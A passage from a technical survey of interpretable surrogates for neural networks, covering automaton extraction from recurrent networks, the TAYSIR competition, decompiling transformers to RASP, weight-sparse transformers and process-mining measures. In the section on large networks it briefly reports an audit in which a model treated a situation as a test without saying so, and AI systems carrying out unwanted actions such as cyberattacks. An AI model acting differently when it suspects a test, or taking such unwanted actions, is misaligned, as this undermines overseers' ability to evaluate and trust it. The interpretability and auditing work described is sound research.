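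The method recovered the correct automaton in under two seconds from each network trained on the Tomita grammars, seven small languages often used as a benchmark. A harder test used networks trained on random ten-state automata over a three-letter alphabet. Eight of the nine extracted automata had 10 or 11 states, and the ninth had 155. On average, they agreed with their networks on at least 99.8% of random strings, even strings of 1,000 symbols. An older method, which splits every dimension of the network's state in two, often produced more than 60,000 states for the same networks and had not finished after 1,000 seconds.

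Balanced brackets are a harder case, because no finite automaton can handle unlimited nesting. Each hypothesis handled brackets up to some depth, and each counterexample raised that depth by one. After 400 seconds the extracted automata reached depth 8, whereas random sampling reached only depth 2 for one network and 3 for the other. Almost all random strings are unbalanced, so sampling rarely tests deeply nested balanced ones.

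Extraction usually ran out of time when the network had failed to learn the intended rule. One LSTM, trained to recognise simple email addresses, classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly. After about three minutes, the program proposed an automaton with 134 states that was hardly better than chance on the training strings. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could represent what this network had learned.

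### Networks that predict the next symbol

A network trained to predict the next symbol may give slightly different probabilities after every prefix, so an exact automaton would need a separate state for each one. Weiss and colleagues therefore introduced a tolerance when they extended L* to such networks in 2019. Their table contains conditional probabilities, and two prefixes match if no probability differs by more than, say, 0.1. This makes grouping harder. If three prefixes give a symbol probabilities of 0.30, 0.38 and 0.46, the second matches both of the others, but the first and third do not match each other. The algorithm therefore forms groups in which every pair matches, and splits a group further if the same symbol would lead from it to two different groups.

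The extracted automaton can depend heavily on the tolerance. On one artificial problem from the SPiCe competition, with a tolerance of 0.1, the algorithm accepted an automaton with a single state, which gives the same prediction after every prefix. Its most probable symbol differed from the network's in 37.6% of cases. With a tolerance of 0.05, and without the thresholds that normally exclude unlikely strings, the automaton had 152 states and its most probable symbol differed in 9.3% of cases.

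Weiss and colleagues compared their automata with three other surrogates for the same networks: n-gram tables, weighted automata from spectral learning, and automata that the state-merging algorithm ALERGIA learned from strings sampled from the network. The ALERGIA automata were small, with 7 to 66 states, but their top prediction differed from the network's in 35% to 81% of cases, and they were not the most faithful on any of the ten SPiCe problems. The table shows the same measure on seven of those problems for Weiss and colleagues' automata, the n-gram tables and the spectral automata.

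| Problem | Extracted automaton | Its states | Spectral | n-gram | Its table entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial 1 | 9.3% | 152 | 31.9% | 33.7% | 8,421 |
| Artificial 2 | 8.0% | 962 | 26.3% | 27.8% | 1,111 |
| Artificial 3 | 32.7% | 675 | 46.6% | 46.0% | 1,111 |
| English verbs | 30.1% | 4,999 | 45.3% | 9.9% | 186,601 |
| Software, up to 60 symbols | 59.3% | 5,000 | 70.5% | 28.5% | 127,817 |
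| Software, up to 11 symbols | 50.3% | 4,992 | 30.3% | 12.3% | 44,533 |
| Proteins | 65.1% | 4,987 | 84.5% | 34.8% | 153,688 |

The n-grams were the most faithful surrogates on six of the ten problems, which came from language, software and biology. They also had the best NDCG, the ranking score from the SPiCe competition. The comparison was not quite equal, since the n-grams used 5 million strings sampled from the network, while the extraction had to stop at 5,000 prefixes, before it finished. More prefixes might have made the automata more faithful, but they already had far too many states for anyone to read.

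The results were reversed on three small languages designed to require unlimited memory. There the extracted automata had 9, 5 and 4 states, as many as the originals, and always matched the network's top choice. The best n-grams differed from it in 12% to 19% of cases.

These figures also indicate how much of a network's accuracy a surrogate can keep. If the surrogate's top choice differs from the network's in a share d of cases, its accuracy can be at most d lower. In the 2026 comparison on business logs, a 5-gram learned directly from the data was within 2.5 percentage points of the LSTM on four of five logs. An automaton extracted from the LSTM would be certain to beat the 5-gram on those four logs only if it disagreed with the LSTM in fewer than 2.5% of cases. On the six problems where n-grams led, the extracted automata disagreed with their networks in 30% to 65% of cases.

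### Spectral extraction

In *Explaining Black Boxes on Sequential Data using Weighted Automata*, Ayache, Eyraud and Goudian (2018) apply spectral learning to networks. They fill the method's table of prefixes and suffixes with the probabilities that the network assigns to whole strings, instead of frequencies from a dataset. L* needs a new state for every distinct row, whereas spectral learning needs one only for a row that is not a weighted sum of others. In the example with an even number of a's, every row equals either the row for the empty prefix or the row for a, so both approaches find two states. In general, spectral learning can describe a table with fewer states, but its weights may be negative.

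The user chooses how many prefixes and suffixes to include and how many states to keep. The method uses only the network's outputs, so it works with any model that assigns numbers to strings.

On 46 of the 48 artificial problems from the PAutomaC competition, the extracted automaton had nearly the same perplexity as the network. About 25 states were often enough. These results are somewhat flattering, because Ayache and colleagues tried up to 100 states and three table sizes, and reported the best score for each measure separately. Some automata also gave negative weights to strings. On data from fuel sensors in trucks, automata with many states did this for over 40% of the test strings. To calculate perplexity, Ayache and colleagues replaced each negative value with 10⁻³⁰. The replacement made little difference, because the network gave those strings extremely low probabilities.

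They admit that such automata become hard to read as the number of states grows, and suggest keeping fewer states if readability matters more than fidelity. For one problem, five states were enough to match the network's perplexity to within 0.2%. Even with only five states, they left the arrows with the smallest weights out of the drawing.

### The TAYSIR competition

In spring 2023, Eyraud, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *TAYSIR Competition*, invited teams to extract simpler models from networks that the organisers had already trained. The name is Arabic for "simple" and stands for "Transformers+RNN: Algorithms to Yield Simple and Interpretable Representations". Track 1 had 11 networks that accept or reject strings, and Track 2 had 10 language models. Most were recurrent networks, with one transformer in each track. More than 40 teams registered and seven submitted models. A lower score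 was better:

Score = ½ × error × C + ¼ × memory ratio + ¼ × time ratio

The error measures how much the surrogate disagrees with the network, whether or not the network is right. In Track 1, it is the share of strings that the two classify differently, and C is 1. In Track 2, it is the mean squared difference between their outputs, and C is a large number that keeps this very small value from being negligible. The two ratios are the surrogate's memory use and running time, each divided by the network's.

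Half of the score was therefore meant to reward simplicity, but memory and running time are poor measures of whether a person can understand a model. They also barely reflected the size of the automaton. The software that ran the submissions used about 120 megabytes even for a program that always returned the same value, and this amount varied with library versions. An automaton with 1,000 states and ten symbols needs only 37 kilobytes. The overall winners used 120 megabytes for an automaton with 8 states and 122 megabytes for one with 7,708.

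The winners explain their method in *Testing-based Black-box Extraction of Simple Models from RNNs and Transformers* (Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig, 2023). They used L* and a related algorithm called KV, and searched for counterexamples by testing many strings on the network. KV adds states one at a time, so they could stop it early when a network did not behave like a finite automaton. For Track 2, they sorted the network's outputs into 10 to 200 intervals and had the automaton predict the average of an interval. According to the organisers' table, they won nine of the ten tasks in Track 2 and four of the eleven in Track 1. The team kawa_yo won the other seven Track 1 tasks. On six of those, the three leading teams' models showed almost no disagreement with the network, and memory use decided the order.

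The proposal worked as intended on the easy tasks. Five of the Track 1 networks behaved exactly like automata with 2 to 9 states on the test strings. Even here, the size depended on how thorough the search for counterexamples was, and a stronger search turned one 8-state automaton into one with 10 states. On another task, Mayr, Yovine and colleagues submitted an automaton with 2 states (*Results of Neural-Checker Toolbox in Taysir 2023 Competition*, 2023), and the winners submitted one with 18. Each disagreed with the network on at most two strings in 100,000, but the winners' stronger search found many strings on which even the 18-state automaton was wrong.

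On the first task, an automaton with 200 states differed from the network on 12% of strings, and one with 7,708 states differed on 7.5%. Mayr and colleagues extracted an automaton with about 38,400 states, which differed on 8.4%. The network had learned a language that a finite automaton can describe and was 99.8% accurate on its own test data, but the winners suspect that its actual behaviour is more complicated. On a task with protein sequences, Mayr and colleagues got their best result from a model that always answers "false". It differed from the network on 32.7% of sequences, the same rate as the model that won the task.

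A surrogate can also faithfully copy a bad model. For a second network trained on the same proteins, the winners stopped KV after 500 rounds and had an automaton that disagreed with the network on only 0.8% of sequences. But the network was right about only 60% of its test proteins, so the automaton mostly describes the network's mistakes and guesses.

In Track 2, a low error did not necessarily mean that an automaton matched its network closely. Mayr and colleagues had an error of zero with a five-state automaton on protein data from the SPiCe competition. Weiss and colleagues had extracted an automaton with nearly 5,000 states from another network trained on the same data, and its top choice differed from the network's most of the time. The results probably differ because long sequences have tiny probabilities, so any surrogate that returns tiny numbers will have almost no squared error.

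### How an automaton forms inside a network

Extraction works so well on simple tasks because recurrent networks can develop something close to a finite automaton during training. Van Rossem and Saxe (2025) observed this in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*. They trained a recurrent network with 100 units on all sequences of up to ten zeros and ones to report whether a sequence contains an odd number of ones, which is the earlier example with different symbols. After each pass through the data, they extracted an automaton by treating each distinct internal state of the network as a state of the automaton and recording which state each symbol led to.

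At first the automaton had few states and its outputs were random. It then grew into a complete tree, with a separate state for each training sequence, so the network had memorised the answers. When the training error reached zero, states began to merge. Once enough had merged for every arrow to lead back to an existing state, the network suddenly became accurate on sequences of any length (the researchers tested up to 10,000 symbols). The final automaton still had many more states than necessary, but a standard algorithm reduced it to the expected two.

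This resembles state merging in grammar inference, except that the network doesn't explicitly compare continuations. Van Rossem and Saxe explain the merging by continuity. If two sequences require the same outputs from then on and their internal states are close together, moving one state towards the other is a quick way to reduce the error. All 103,460 pairs that merged agreed on all future outputs. Merging required enough training data and small initial weights. Without these, the network kept the tree and was no better than chance on longer sequences.

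Some extraction methods use this clustering directly. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle, 2025) applies it to networks that read numbers. An ordinary automaton would need an arrow for every possible number, so the paper uses lattice automata, which label their arrows with intervals. The program builds a prefix tree from recorded runs of the network, then merges nodes whose internal states point in similar directions. On seven languages of decimal numbers, such as "no three negative numbers in a row", the automata had one to four states and agreed with the networks on every test. The rules of these languages, which are number versions of the Tomita grammars, depend only on whether a number is negative. The user has to choose how to divide the numbers in advance, and if the division is too coarse, the method cannot produce a faithful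 automaton. For sensor readings from a real machine, finding the right division may take most of the effort.

### Turning transformers into programs

A transformer has no running state that it updates after every symbol, and van Rossem and Saxe found no clear merging in the hidden layer of the transformer they tested. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) therefore extracts programs instead of automata. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose basic operations correspond to those of a transformer, such as selecting earlier positions and averaging what they contain.

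The first step translates the network into a program that behaves identically, provided that linear steps can replace the network's normalisation steps. This program is enormous because it has separate variables for all the paths that information can take through the layers. The second step removes every part that makes little difference to the output and, where possible, replaces the remaining matrices with simple operations such as "select positions with the same symbol". For one four-layer transformer trained to find the most frequent symbol in a string, pruning reduced the program from 16,201,616 lines to three.

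Another short program describes a transformer that predicts which brackets may come next when nesting can be at most four deep. It calculates the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and the start marker in the prefix. Since there is exactly one start marker, the program can calculate from these shares how many brackets are open. It allows an opening bracket if fewer than four are open, a closing bracket if at least one is open, and the end of the string if none are. A person can check this rule without knowing the network's weights.

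Huang and colleagues count a program as a success if, on at least 90% of inputs, it matches the transformer at every position tested in training. The method succeeded for all the algorithmic-task networks that generalised to inputs longer than those in training, and for 9 of the 14 formal-language networks that did. It failed for every network that did not generalise, and these are the networks whose behaviour most needs explaining. A network that has learned a simple general rule is evidently easier to turn into a readable program.

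These were small transformers, each trained on a single task. Huang and colleagues think simple programs are unlikely to express whole language models, because the training data is too varied, but they think language models may contain readable subprograms for particular tasks. One of their extracted programs copies a string by finding the previous occurrence of the current symbol and repeating the symbol that followed it. Other researchers have found this mechanism in language models.

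### Small surrogates and faithful ones

Rudin objected to surrogates because a completely faithful one could replace the original, and any other is sometimes wrong about it. On the easiest tasks, the automaton can replace the network and is the better model to use because it is smaller and faster. The network is then only a way of learning the automaton. Rudin's second point applies to programs that pass at 90%, because they may disagree with the transformer on one input in ten, and a reader cannot tell from the program which inputs those are.

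An unfaithful surrogate can also be convincing. For example, da Silva and Yovine examined a transformer trained to recognise balanced brackets. An existing extraction method assumes that the network rejects all unbalanced strings, so it never uses the network's outputs for them. After 136 queries, the method produced the two-rule textbook grammar for balanced brackets. A reader would naturally conclude that the transformer had learned the task.

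da Silva and Yovine then changed the method so that it also learned from the transformer's answers to unbalanced strings. It made 12,001 such queries, and the transformer accepted the string in 9,535 of them. This is not an estimate of the error rate on unbalanced strings in general, because the algorithm chose the queries and different queries can contain the same string. But it leaves no doubt that the neat grammar was a poor description of the transformer. The new automaton had 53 states, and the grammar derived from it had 259 rules, most of them unreachable or duplicates. On balanced strings, the two grammars gave the same answers in every test. The short grammar was correct about the strings that the method had asked about, and it looked right because it matched what people expected the transformer to have learned.

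Extraction can be worth doing even if nobody uses the surrogate, which is a good reply to Rudin. The program runs the network on every proposed counterexample, so any mistake it finds is a real one. The LSTM with perfect test scores on email addresses accepted the invalid addresses "25.net" and "5x.nem". The program found the first in 1.6 seconds, while a search with random strings found no counterexamples in 400 seconds. One of the bracket networks with perfect training accuracy accepted a string with unbalanced brackets, which random sampling also missed. Extraction didn't produce a complete, faithful automaton in either case, but it found errors that were not apparent from the test scores.

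This use requires knowing the right answer. A person can see that "25.net" is not an email address, and a program can check whether brackets balance, but a hospital log has no such rule for what must happen next. If an extracted automaton and the network predict different next steps for a patient, the automaton is unfaithful to the network, but the disagreement does not show whether the network is wrong.

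## Transformers trained with mostly zero weights

Extraction starts from a network already trained for accuracy. Another option is to train the network to be readable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried this at OpenAI by forcing most of a transformer's weights to be zero. They could vary the share of zeros and the size of the network separately, and so measure how readability and predictive performance change together within one family of models. The comparisons between automata, Petri nets and LSTMs can't do this, because those models also differ in many other ways.

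In an ordinary transformer, nearly every weight is nonzero, and a neuron (a unit that combines its inputs into one number) can have thousands of connections. Many neurons seem to respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, the idea that a network has more concepts to represent than neurons and so spreads each concept over many of them. A network whose neurons have only a few connections each is much less able to do this.

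### The training

For each position in the text, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Each place in the list is a channel. Gao and colleagues trained their models to predict the next token of Python code. Most of the models had 2,048 channels, eight layers and a context of at most 256 tokens.

After each training step, the program keeps the largest weights in each matrix, whatever their sign, and sets the others to zero. It starts by keeping all the weights and gradually lowers the number it keeps, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero at the end. A weight set to zero can return, because the program still calculates an update for every weight, and a large enough update will put it back among the largest. The activations, which are the numbers the network computes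 for a particular input, are also mildly sparse. At various points in the network, only the largest quarter of them stay nonzero.

One part of the model is deliberately dense, a table with an entry for every pair of tokens. The table raises or lowers the score of each possible next token according to the current one, much like a first-order Markov chain built into the transformer. It improved the predictions, and it means the sparse weights don't have to store which tokens usually follow which. Gao and colleagues accepted the dense table because a table of pairs is simple to interpret.

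### Circuit size as a measure of interpretability

To measure how readable a model was, the researchers wrote 20 small tasks in which it chose between two possible next tokens. In one, the model must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. In another, it must follow a variable with `.add` if the variable began as a set, or with `+=` if it began as a string. In others, it chooses between `in` and a colon in the first line of a loop, or guesses from a file's name whether the program will read the file or write to it.

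For each task, a pruning program searches for the smallest set of nodes that can do the task with a loss of 0.15. With natural logarithms, this loss corresponds to giving the correct token a probability of about 86%. The nodes are individual neurons, attention channels, and places where a layer reads from or writes to a residual channel. The program removes a node by fixing its activation at its average over the training text, so that it no longer responds to the input.

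The circuit for that task consists of the remaining nodes and the nonzero weights that connect them, called edges. Gao and colleagues score a model by the geometric mean of its circuits' edge counts across the 20 tasks, so that one huge circuit does not dominate the score. For two circuits with 10 and 1,000 edges, the geometric mean is 100, whereas the ordinary average is 505.

The sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those of a dense model with about the same pretraining loss, the average log loss on ordinary code. In the reverse test, removing the circuit's nodes and leaving the rest of the network intact made the model do much worse on the tasks. The circuits were therefore both sufficient and necessary for the tasks.

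The factor of 16 may partly reflect how connections are counted. The pruning program can remove nodes but not individual connections. If 20 nodes in a dense model feed 20 others, all 400 connections count, including any that hardly matter. In the sparse model, training has already removed most connections. Gao and colleagues say that pruning connections directly would be ideal, which would make this comparison fairer.

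### The trade-off

With the total number of weights fixed, increasing the share of zeros made the circuits smaller but raised the pretraining loss. This is a trade-off between interpretability and capability, at least as this study defines them. The trade-off depended on model size. When Gao and colleagues made a model wider and kept the number of nonzero weights the same, its loss fell and its circuits became smaller. A wider model can do anything the narrower one can, since it can leave the extra neurons unused, and its neurons have fewer connections on average.

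Training on more text, by contrast, lowered the pretraining loss but generally made the circuits larger, so the more accurate models were again harder to interpret.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power for training and use as dense models of comparable capability. The comparison at equal pretraining loss does not account for this difference. Someone with a fixed budget would get a much better predictor by training a dense model. Removing weights does not reduce the computation needed for training proportionally, partly because the program still calculates dense updates, and many neurons in the sparse models end up doing nothing.

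### A circuit that closes quotation marks

Small circuits are useful only if people can understand them, so Gao and colleagues studied three by hand, spending about a day on each. They chose three that looked simple and are therefore not typical of the 20.

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It relies on one attention head, which computes a query at the current position, and a key and a value at each earlier position. The head passes on more of a position's value when the product of the query and that position's key is large. The circuit works as follows:

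1. Near the start of the network, two neurons respond to the token that opens the string. One is positive for both kinds of quotation mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second neuron's signal as its value. The query at the last token is always positive, so the head concentrates on the opening mark.
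3. The head passes on a positive number if the mark was double and a negative number if it was single. This number raises the score of the matching closing mark.

A person could work through this by hand, as Lipton's simulatability requires. However, the circuit explains only the choice between two closing marks, not why the string should end at that point. Its two neurons and two attention channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. On ordinary code, some of the circuit's nodes respond only to what their labels describe, but others also respond to other things.

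### A circuit that counts brackets

In the bracket task, the model has to close a list with `]` if the list is flat and with `]]` if it is nested inside another. The circuit detects opening brackets and uses an attention head whose query is close to zero. Every position then gets the same weight, so the head averages the bracket signal over the whole prefix. This average estimates how deeply the list is nested.

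A second head turns the estimate into a decision. It has an attention sink, a learned constant s in the denominator of the attention weights:

weight of position j = exp(q × kⱼ) / [exp(s) + Σᵢ exp(q × kᵢ)]

Here q is the query, which grows with the estimated depth, and kⱼ is the key at position j. Suppose there are ten positions and s is 5. If every product q × kⱼ is 0, the ten weights add up to 6%, and the head passes on very little. If every product is 10, they add up to more than 99.9%. The head therefore acts almost like a switch that turns on for nested lists.

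This explanation suggests two ways to make the model fail. In a simplified example, the bracket signal is 1 at each opening bracket and 0 elsewhere. After ten tokens, the average is 0.1 for a flat list and 0.2 for a nested one, and a threshold of 0.15 separates them. If a comment before a flat list contains an unmatched opening bracket, the average can rise to 0.2 and the model will close one bracket too many. The model will close one too few if a nested list is 40 tokens long, because the average falls to 0.05.

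Both worked when Gao and colleagues tried them. As a nested list grew longer, the signal for depth faded and the unpruned model began to close the list with a single bracket. Dense models of similar capability also failed on long lists. The explanation of the circuit led to a correct prediction about inputs outside the task, which is better evidence of understanding than the circuit's size. Unlike the bracket program that Huang and colleagues extracted, the circuit as described does not correct for the length of the prefix.

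The simplified description of the bracket circuit leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, and Gao and colleagues merged some redundant parts by hand. The third circuit they studied tracks whether a variable called `current` is a set or a string. One head copies the variable's name to the position where the program creates the set or string. When the name appears again, a second head uses it to find that position and retrieve the type.

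| Circuit | Parts in the explanation | Edges from those parts to the rest of the network |
|---|---|---|
| Closing a string | 2 neurons, 2 attention channels | 41 |
| Counting brackets | 6 channels | 283, plus 1,217 from parts left out |
| Type of a variable | 7 attention channels | 100 |

The last column shows how hard it would be to find the circuit without knowing the task in advance. Gao and colleagues are optimistic about the first circuit and doubtful about the other two. Understanding the whole model would mean finding circuits throughout it without knowing their tasks in advance, because nobody has a list of everything a language model can do.

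### Testing one weight at a time

Weights can also be examined individually, without starting from a task. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether it was possible to describe briefly when a given weight matters, across the full range of text the model was trained for. They set the weight to zero and recorded where the predictions changed most. They then used a language model to generate up to 100 candidate descriptions from those passages, each written as a short Python function. One weight in a model trained on simple stories mattered mostly around speech-related words, such as "called" and "shouted".

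To test a description, they put the weight back only at the positions it picks out. If L₀ is the loss of the complete model, L₁ the loss without the weight and L₂ the loss with the weight restored at those positions, then

recovery = 1 − (L₂ − L₀) / (L₁ − L₀)

They also restored the weight everywhere except at those positions, applied the same formula, and called the result the inverse. For example, suppose removing a weight adds 0.0010 to the loss. If restoring it only at the described positions reduces this excess to 0.0001, the recovery is 0.9. If restoring it everywhere else reduces the excess to 0.0008, the inverse is 0.2. The score is the smaller of the recovery and one minus the inverse, which is 0.8 here. A weight passes if its score is at least 0.75 and the description applies to no more than half of all positions, a limit needed because a description that applied to every position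 would get a perfect score for any weight.

The table shows the share of sampled nonzero weights that passed. The last column is the strictest because it requires a reliably high average score over ten further text samples.

| Model | Same text as the description | New text | Ten further samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (Gao and colleagues) | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
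| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia with 70 million parameters | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two models trained on stories give the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture. By the strictest test, the sparse model had about six times as many weights with a reliable description as the other. Descriptions need to be tested on new text. The first column shows that 12% of Pythia's weights had a description that fitted the text it came from, but almost none of these descriptions were reliable on new text.

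Even so, at least 85% of the nonzero weights in the sparse models failed the strictest test, which had pass rates of 9.6 and 15.0%. The abstract gives a higher range, 12 to 31%, for weights with a description that identifies their use. About a quarter of the weights with the largest effect on the loss passed. The experiment covered only weights in the layers of neurons, not those in the attention heads. A description of when a weight matters does not necessarily explain what it contributes.

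Drori (2026) built the sparse story model by combining a sparse core with a dense output layer. According to Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, this design loses less predictive performance than making the whole network sparse. This also suggests that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability depends on which parts of the network have to be readable.

### Prospects for larger models

Gao and colleagues struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think sparse models of this kind are unlikely ever to be as efficient as dense ones, so they rule out training an interpretable model at the level of the leading systems. At best, they hope for a series of sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. The circuits in these sparse models might show researchers what to look for in larger ones. They also acknowledge that circuits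 for complex behaviour could be enormous, and that some behaviour may have no simple description.

Barez, Wu and colleagues reach a similar assessment in their November 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. They call the gains in interpretability potentially substantial and name unstable training and poor scalability as the main limitations. They are slightly more hopeful about size, suggesting that larger sparse models may lead to systems that are both capable and more interpretable. This is based on improvements from widening small models, which are weak evidence about models thousands of times larger.

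Sparsity can also apply to attention alone. The survey describes how researchers fine-tuned a trained language model so that each attention head attended to only a few tokens, and the model performed nearly the same as before. Sparse attention makes it easier to see where information comes from, though the weights that process it remain dense.

Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the two together with "bridges", which translate each model's activations into the other's at every layer. Unlike an extracted automaton, the sparse model has to match the dense model's internal activity as well as its outputs. In one test, they gave the sparse model a prompt containing a double quotation mark and changed its signal for the type of mark from double to single. When they carried this change over the bridge, the dense model became much more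 likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar test with colons at the end of a line had a weaker effect. Both tests used a four-layer dense model, and they call the results preliminary.

### Understanding a large network as a whole

Nobody has a complete account of how a leading language model works, and two of the best-known teams have stopped making one their main goal. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear more directly on safety. Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). The Anthropic team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components, but it now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

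One reason for the change is that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved hard to obtain. Lindsey also gives practical reasons. AI systems have carried out unwanted actions, including cyberattacks on real targets, and investigators need to know what led to them. Newer models can also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so their text may reveal less than it used to.

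One method used at Anthropic translates a model's activations into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. A description that leaves out too much makes the reconstruction worse. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method revealed cases where the model treated a situation as a test without saying so. But the training directly rewards only good reconstruction, not faithful descriptions. The descriptions are explanations after the fact, and Lindsey does not yet consider such tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

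Some researchers are more optimistic about understanding dense networks. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, of the company Goodfire, argues that the field misread its early evidence for superposition. A neuron can have separate roles for positive and negative activations, and each counts as a "neuron pole". Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the poles in Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, have one main job. In 2023, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in an older model. The 90% estimate comes from preliminary audits, and Cammarata warns that it depends on what counts as a single job.

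Two studies from November 2026 support parts of this view. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper, concludes that short descriptions can capture what neurons do and predict when they respond. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons add to a model's output. One neuron in a Llama model added the name "John" both for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by the inputs that activate it, this neuron seems to have two unrelated jobs, but it contributes the same thing in both cases. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

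These findings are compatible with the low scores of individual weights in dense models. A neuron can have one clear function and thousands of incoming weights, each with an effect too small to matter in any particular case. Sparse training would then be unnecessary for making neurons readable, though it would still help a reader trace how one neuron affects another. Neither a label for every neuron nor a short list of connections explains the whole network. Barez and colleagues make this point about all such features, which they regard as units for analysis. A full explanation would also have to show how the units interact to produce the model's behaviour.

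## Why learned grammars and process models predict less well

A sparse transformer loses accuracy because researchers set a chosen number of its weights to zero. It is less clear why discovered Petri nets predicted less well in the 2018 comparison, or why grammars and HMMs predict less well on English text. The algorithms may optimize for something other than prediction, or have too little data for the structures they build. A readable structure may also be unable to represent the right probabilities, or the learning problem may be too hard.

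### Aims other than prediction

Process miners judge a discovered model by its fitness, precision, generalisation and simplicity. Syring, Tax and van der Aalst (2019), in *Evaluating Conformance Measures in Process Mining using Conformance Propositions*, define fitness as the share of the observed behaviour that the model allows, and precision as the share of the allowed behaviour that the log contains. If L is the set of different sequences in the log and M the set that the model allows, the simplest versions are

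fitness = |L ∩ M| / |L|

precision = |L ∩ M| / |M|

Generalisation is the probability that future cases will fit the model. Simplicity means that the model has no more parts than it needs.

A model can score perfectly on fitness and precision without being useful. *Mind the Gap* (2025) gives the example of a net that merely lists the recorded sequences, which only restates the log. Generalisation should rule out such nets, but a model that allows any step at any time scores well on it. *Conformance checking* (2020) calls this the "flower" model and uses it as an example of a model that is too general.

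Syring and colleagues accept this consequence. They require that allowing more behaviour never lower a model's generalisation score. Another requirement, which they mark as controversial, gives the top score of 1 to a flower model, which allows everything. None of the three existing measures they examined always meets the first requirement. The benchmark in *Automated Discovery of Process Models from Event Logs* (2017) instead measured generalisation as the average fitness on parts of the log held back from discovery, and a flower model would get a perfect score on that too.

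Such a model scores very differently when it is judged by likelihood on unseen data. Suppose future runs have the same mix as the small log used earlier, with two runs of a,b,c for every three of b,a,c. The last column of the table shows the average log loss for a whole run, including the stop symbol.

| Model | Fitness | Precision | Bits per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allows only b,a,c | 1/2 | 1 | infinite |
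| Petri net, learned probabilities | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| Petri net, equal chances | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| First-order Markov chain | 1 | undefined | 2.91 |
| Flower model, equal chances | 1 | undefined | 8.00 |

Precision is undefined in the last two rows because those models allow infinitely many sequences. The flower model has the same fitness as the Petri net and the best possible generalisation, but it spreads its probability over so many sequences that each real run takes eight bits to encode.

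Equal chances do little harm to prediction here because the two sequences are almost equally common. Polyvyanyy, Moffat and García-Bañuelos (2020), in *An Entropic Relevance Measure for Stochastic Conformance Checking in Process Mining*, give an example where they do more harm. If nine out of ten cases end in failure, a model that predicts failure in half of cases could mislead the people who rely on it. Its log loss is also 1 bit per case, when 0.47 is possible. They criticize the vast majority of discovery methods for leaving choices equally likely.

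Entropic relevance is the average number of bits needed to encode a recorded sequence with the model's probabilities. A cruder background model encodes any sequence that the process model rules out, so the score stays finite. This introduces a likelihood-based score to process mining, but it measures how well a model describes the log rather than how well it predicts new runs.

According to *Probabilistic Process Discovery with Stochastic Process Trees* (2025), most discovery methods that produce probabilities still find the net first, without using how often each sequence occurred, and add the probabilities afterwards. This second step can be difficult. *Statistical process discovery* (2025) describes a method that derives a formula for the probability of each recorded sequence, but the formulas grow so quickly with sequence length that the method fails even on relatively simple nets.

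*Stochastic Directly-Follows Process Discovery Using Grammatical Inference* (Alkhammash, Polyvyanyy and Moffat, 2023) instead learns structure and probabilities together. It uses the state-merging algorithm ALERGIA, with a genetic algorithm to search for settings that give small graphs with good entropic relevance. On real logs, the resulting graphs were smaller than those from a leading discovery method and described the frequencies better. Part of the difference may be that an ordinary directly-follows graph has only one node for each kind of step, while these graphs can have several. In the small log, giving a and b separate nodes for first and second place adds two nodes but reduces the average number of bits needed to encode a run from 2.91 to 0.97. The comparison used the logs the graphs were learned from, so it does not show how well the graphs would predict new runs.

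Discovered nets probably predict process logs poorly mainly because they are built for a purpose other than prediction. The window-based automaton also comes from process mining and was learned from the same logs, but it counts what follows each state, and its error was at most 8% above the best model's.

### Too little data for the structure

State merging does aim to reproduce probabilities. Yet on six of the seven real datasets in the SPiCe competition, a single ALERGIA automaton scored below a 3-gram table. One likely reason is how the algorithm handles rare states. It merges two states unless the share of some continuation differs between them by more than

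(1/√n₁ + 1/√n₂) × √(½ ln(2/α))

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of visits to the two states and α is a setting. Suppose α is 0.05, and c followed half of the 1,000 visits to one state and all four visits to another. The threshold is 0.72 and the difference only 0.5, so the algorithm merges the states and predicts c about half the time in both. If the rare state really does always lead to c, the automaton has lost that fact, and later merges build on the mistake. A larger α would keep more states apart, but their probabilities would then rest on a handful of observations.

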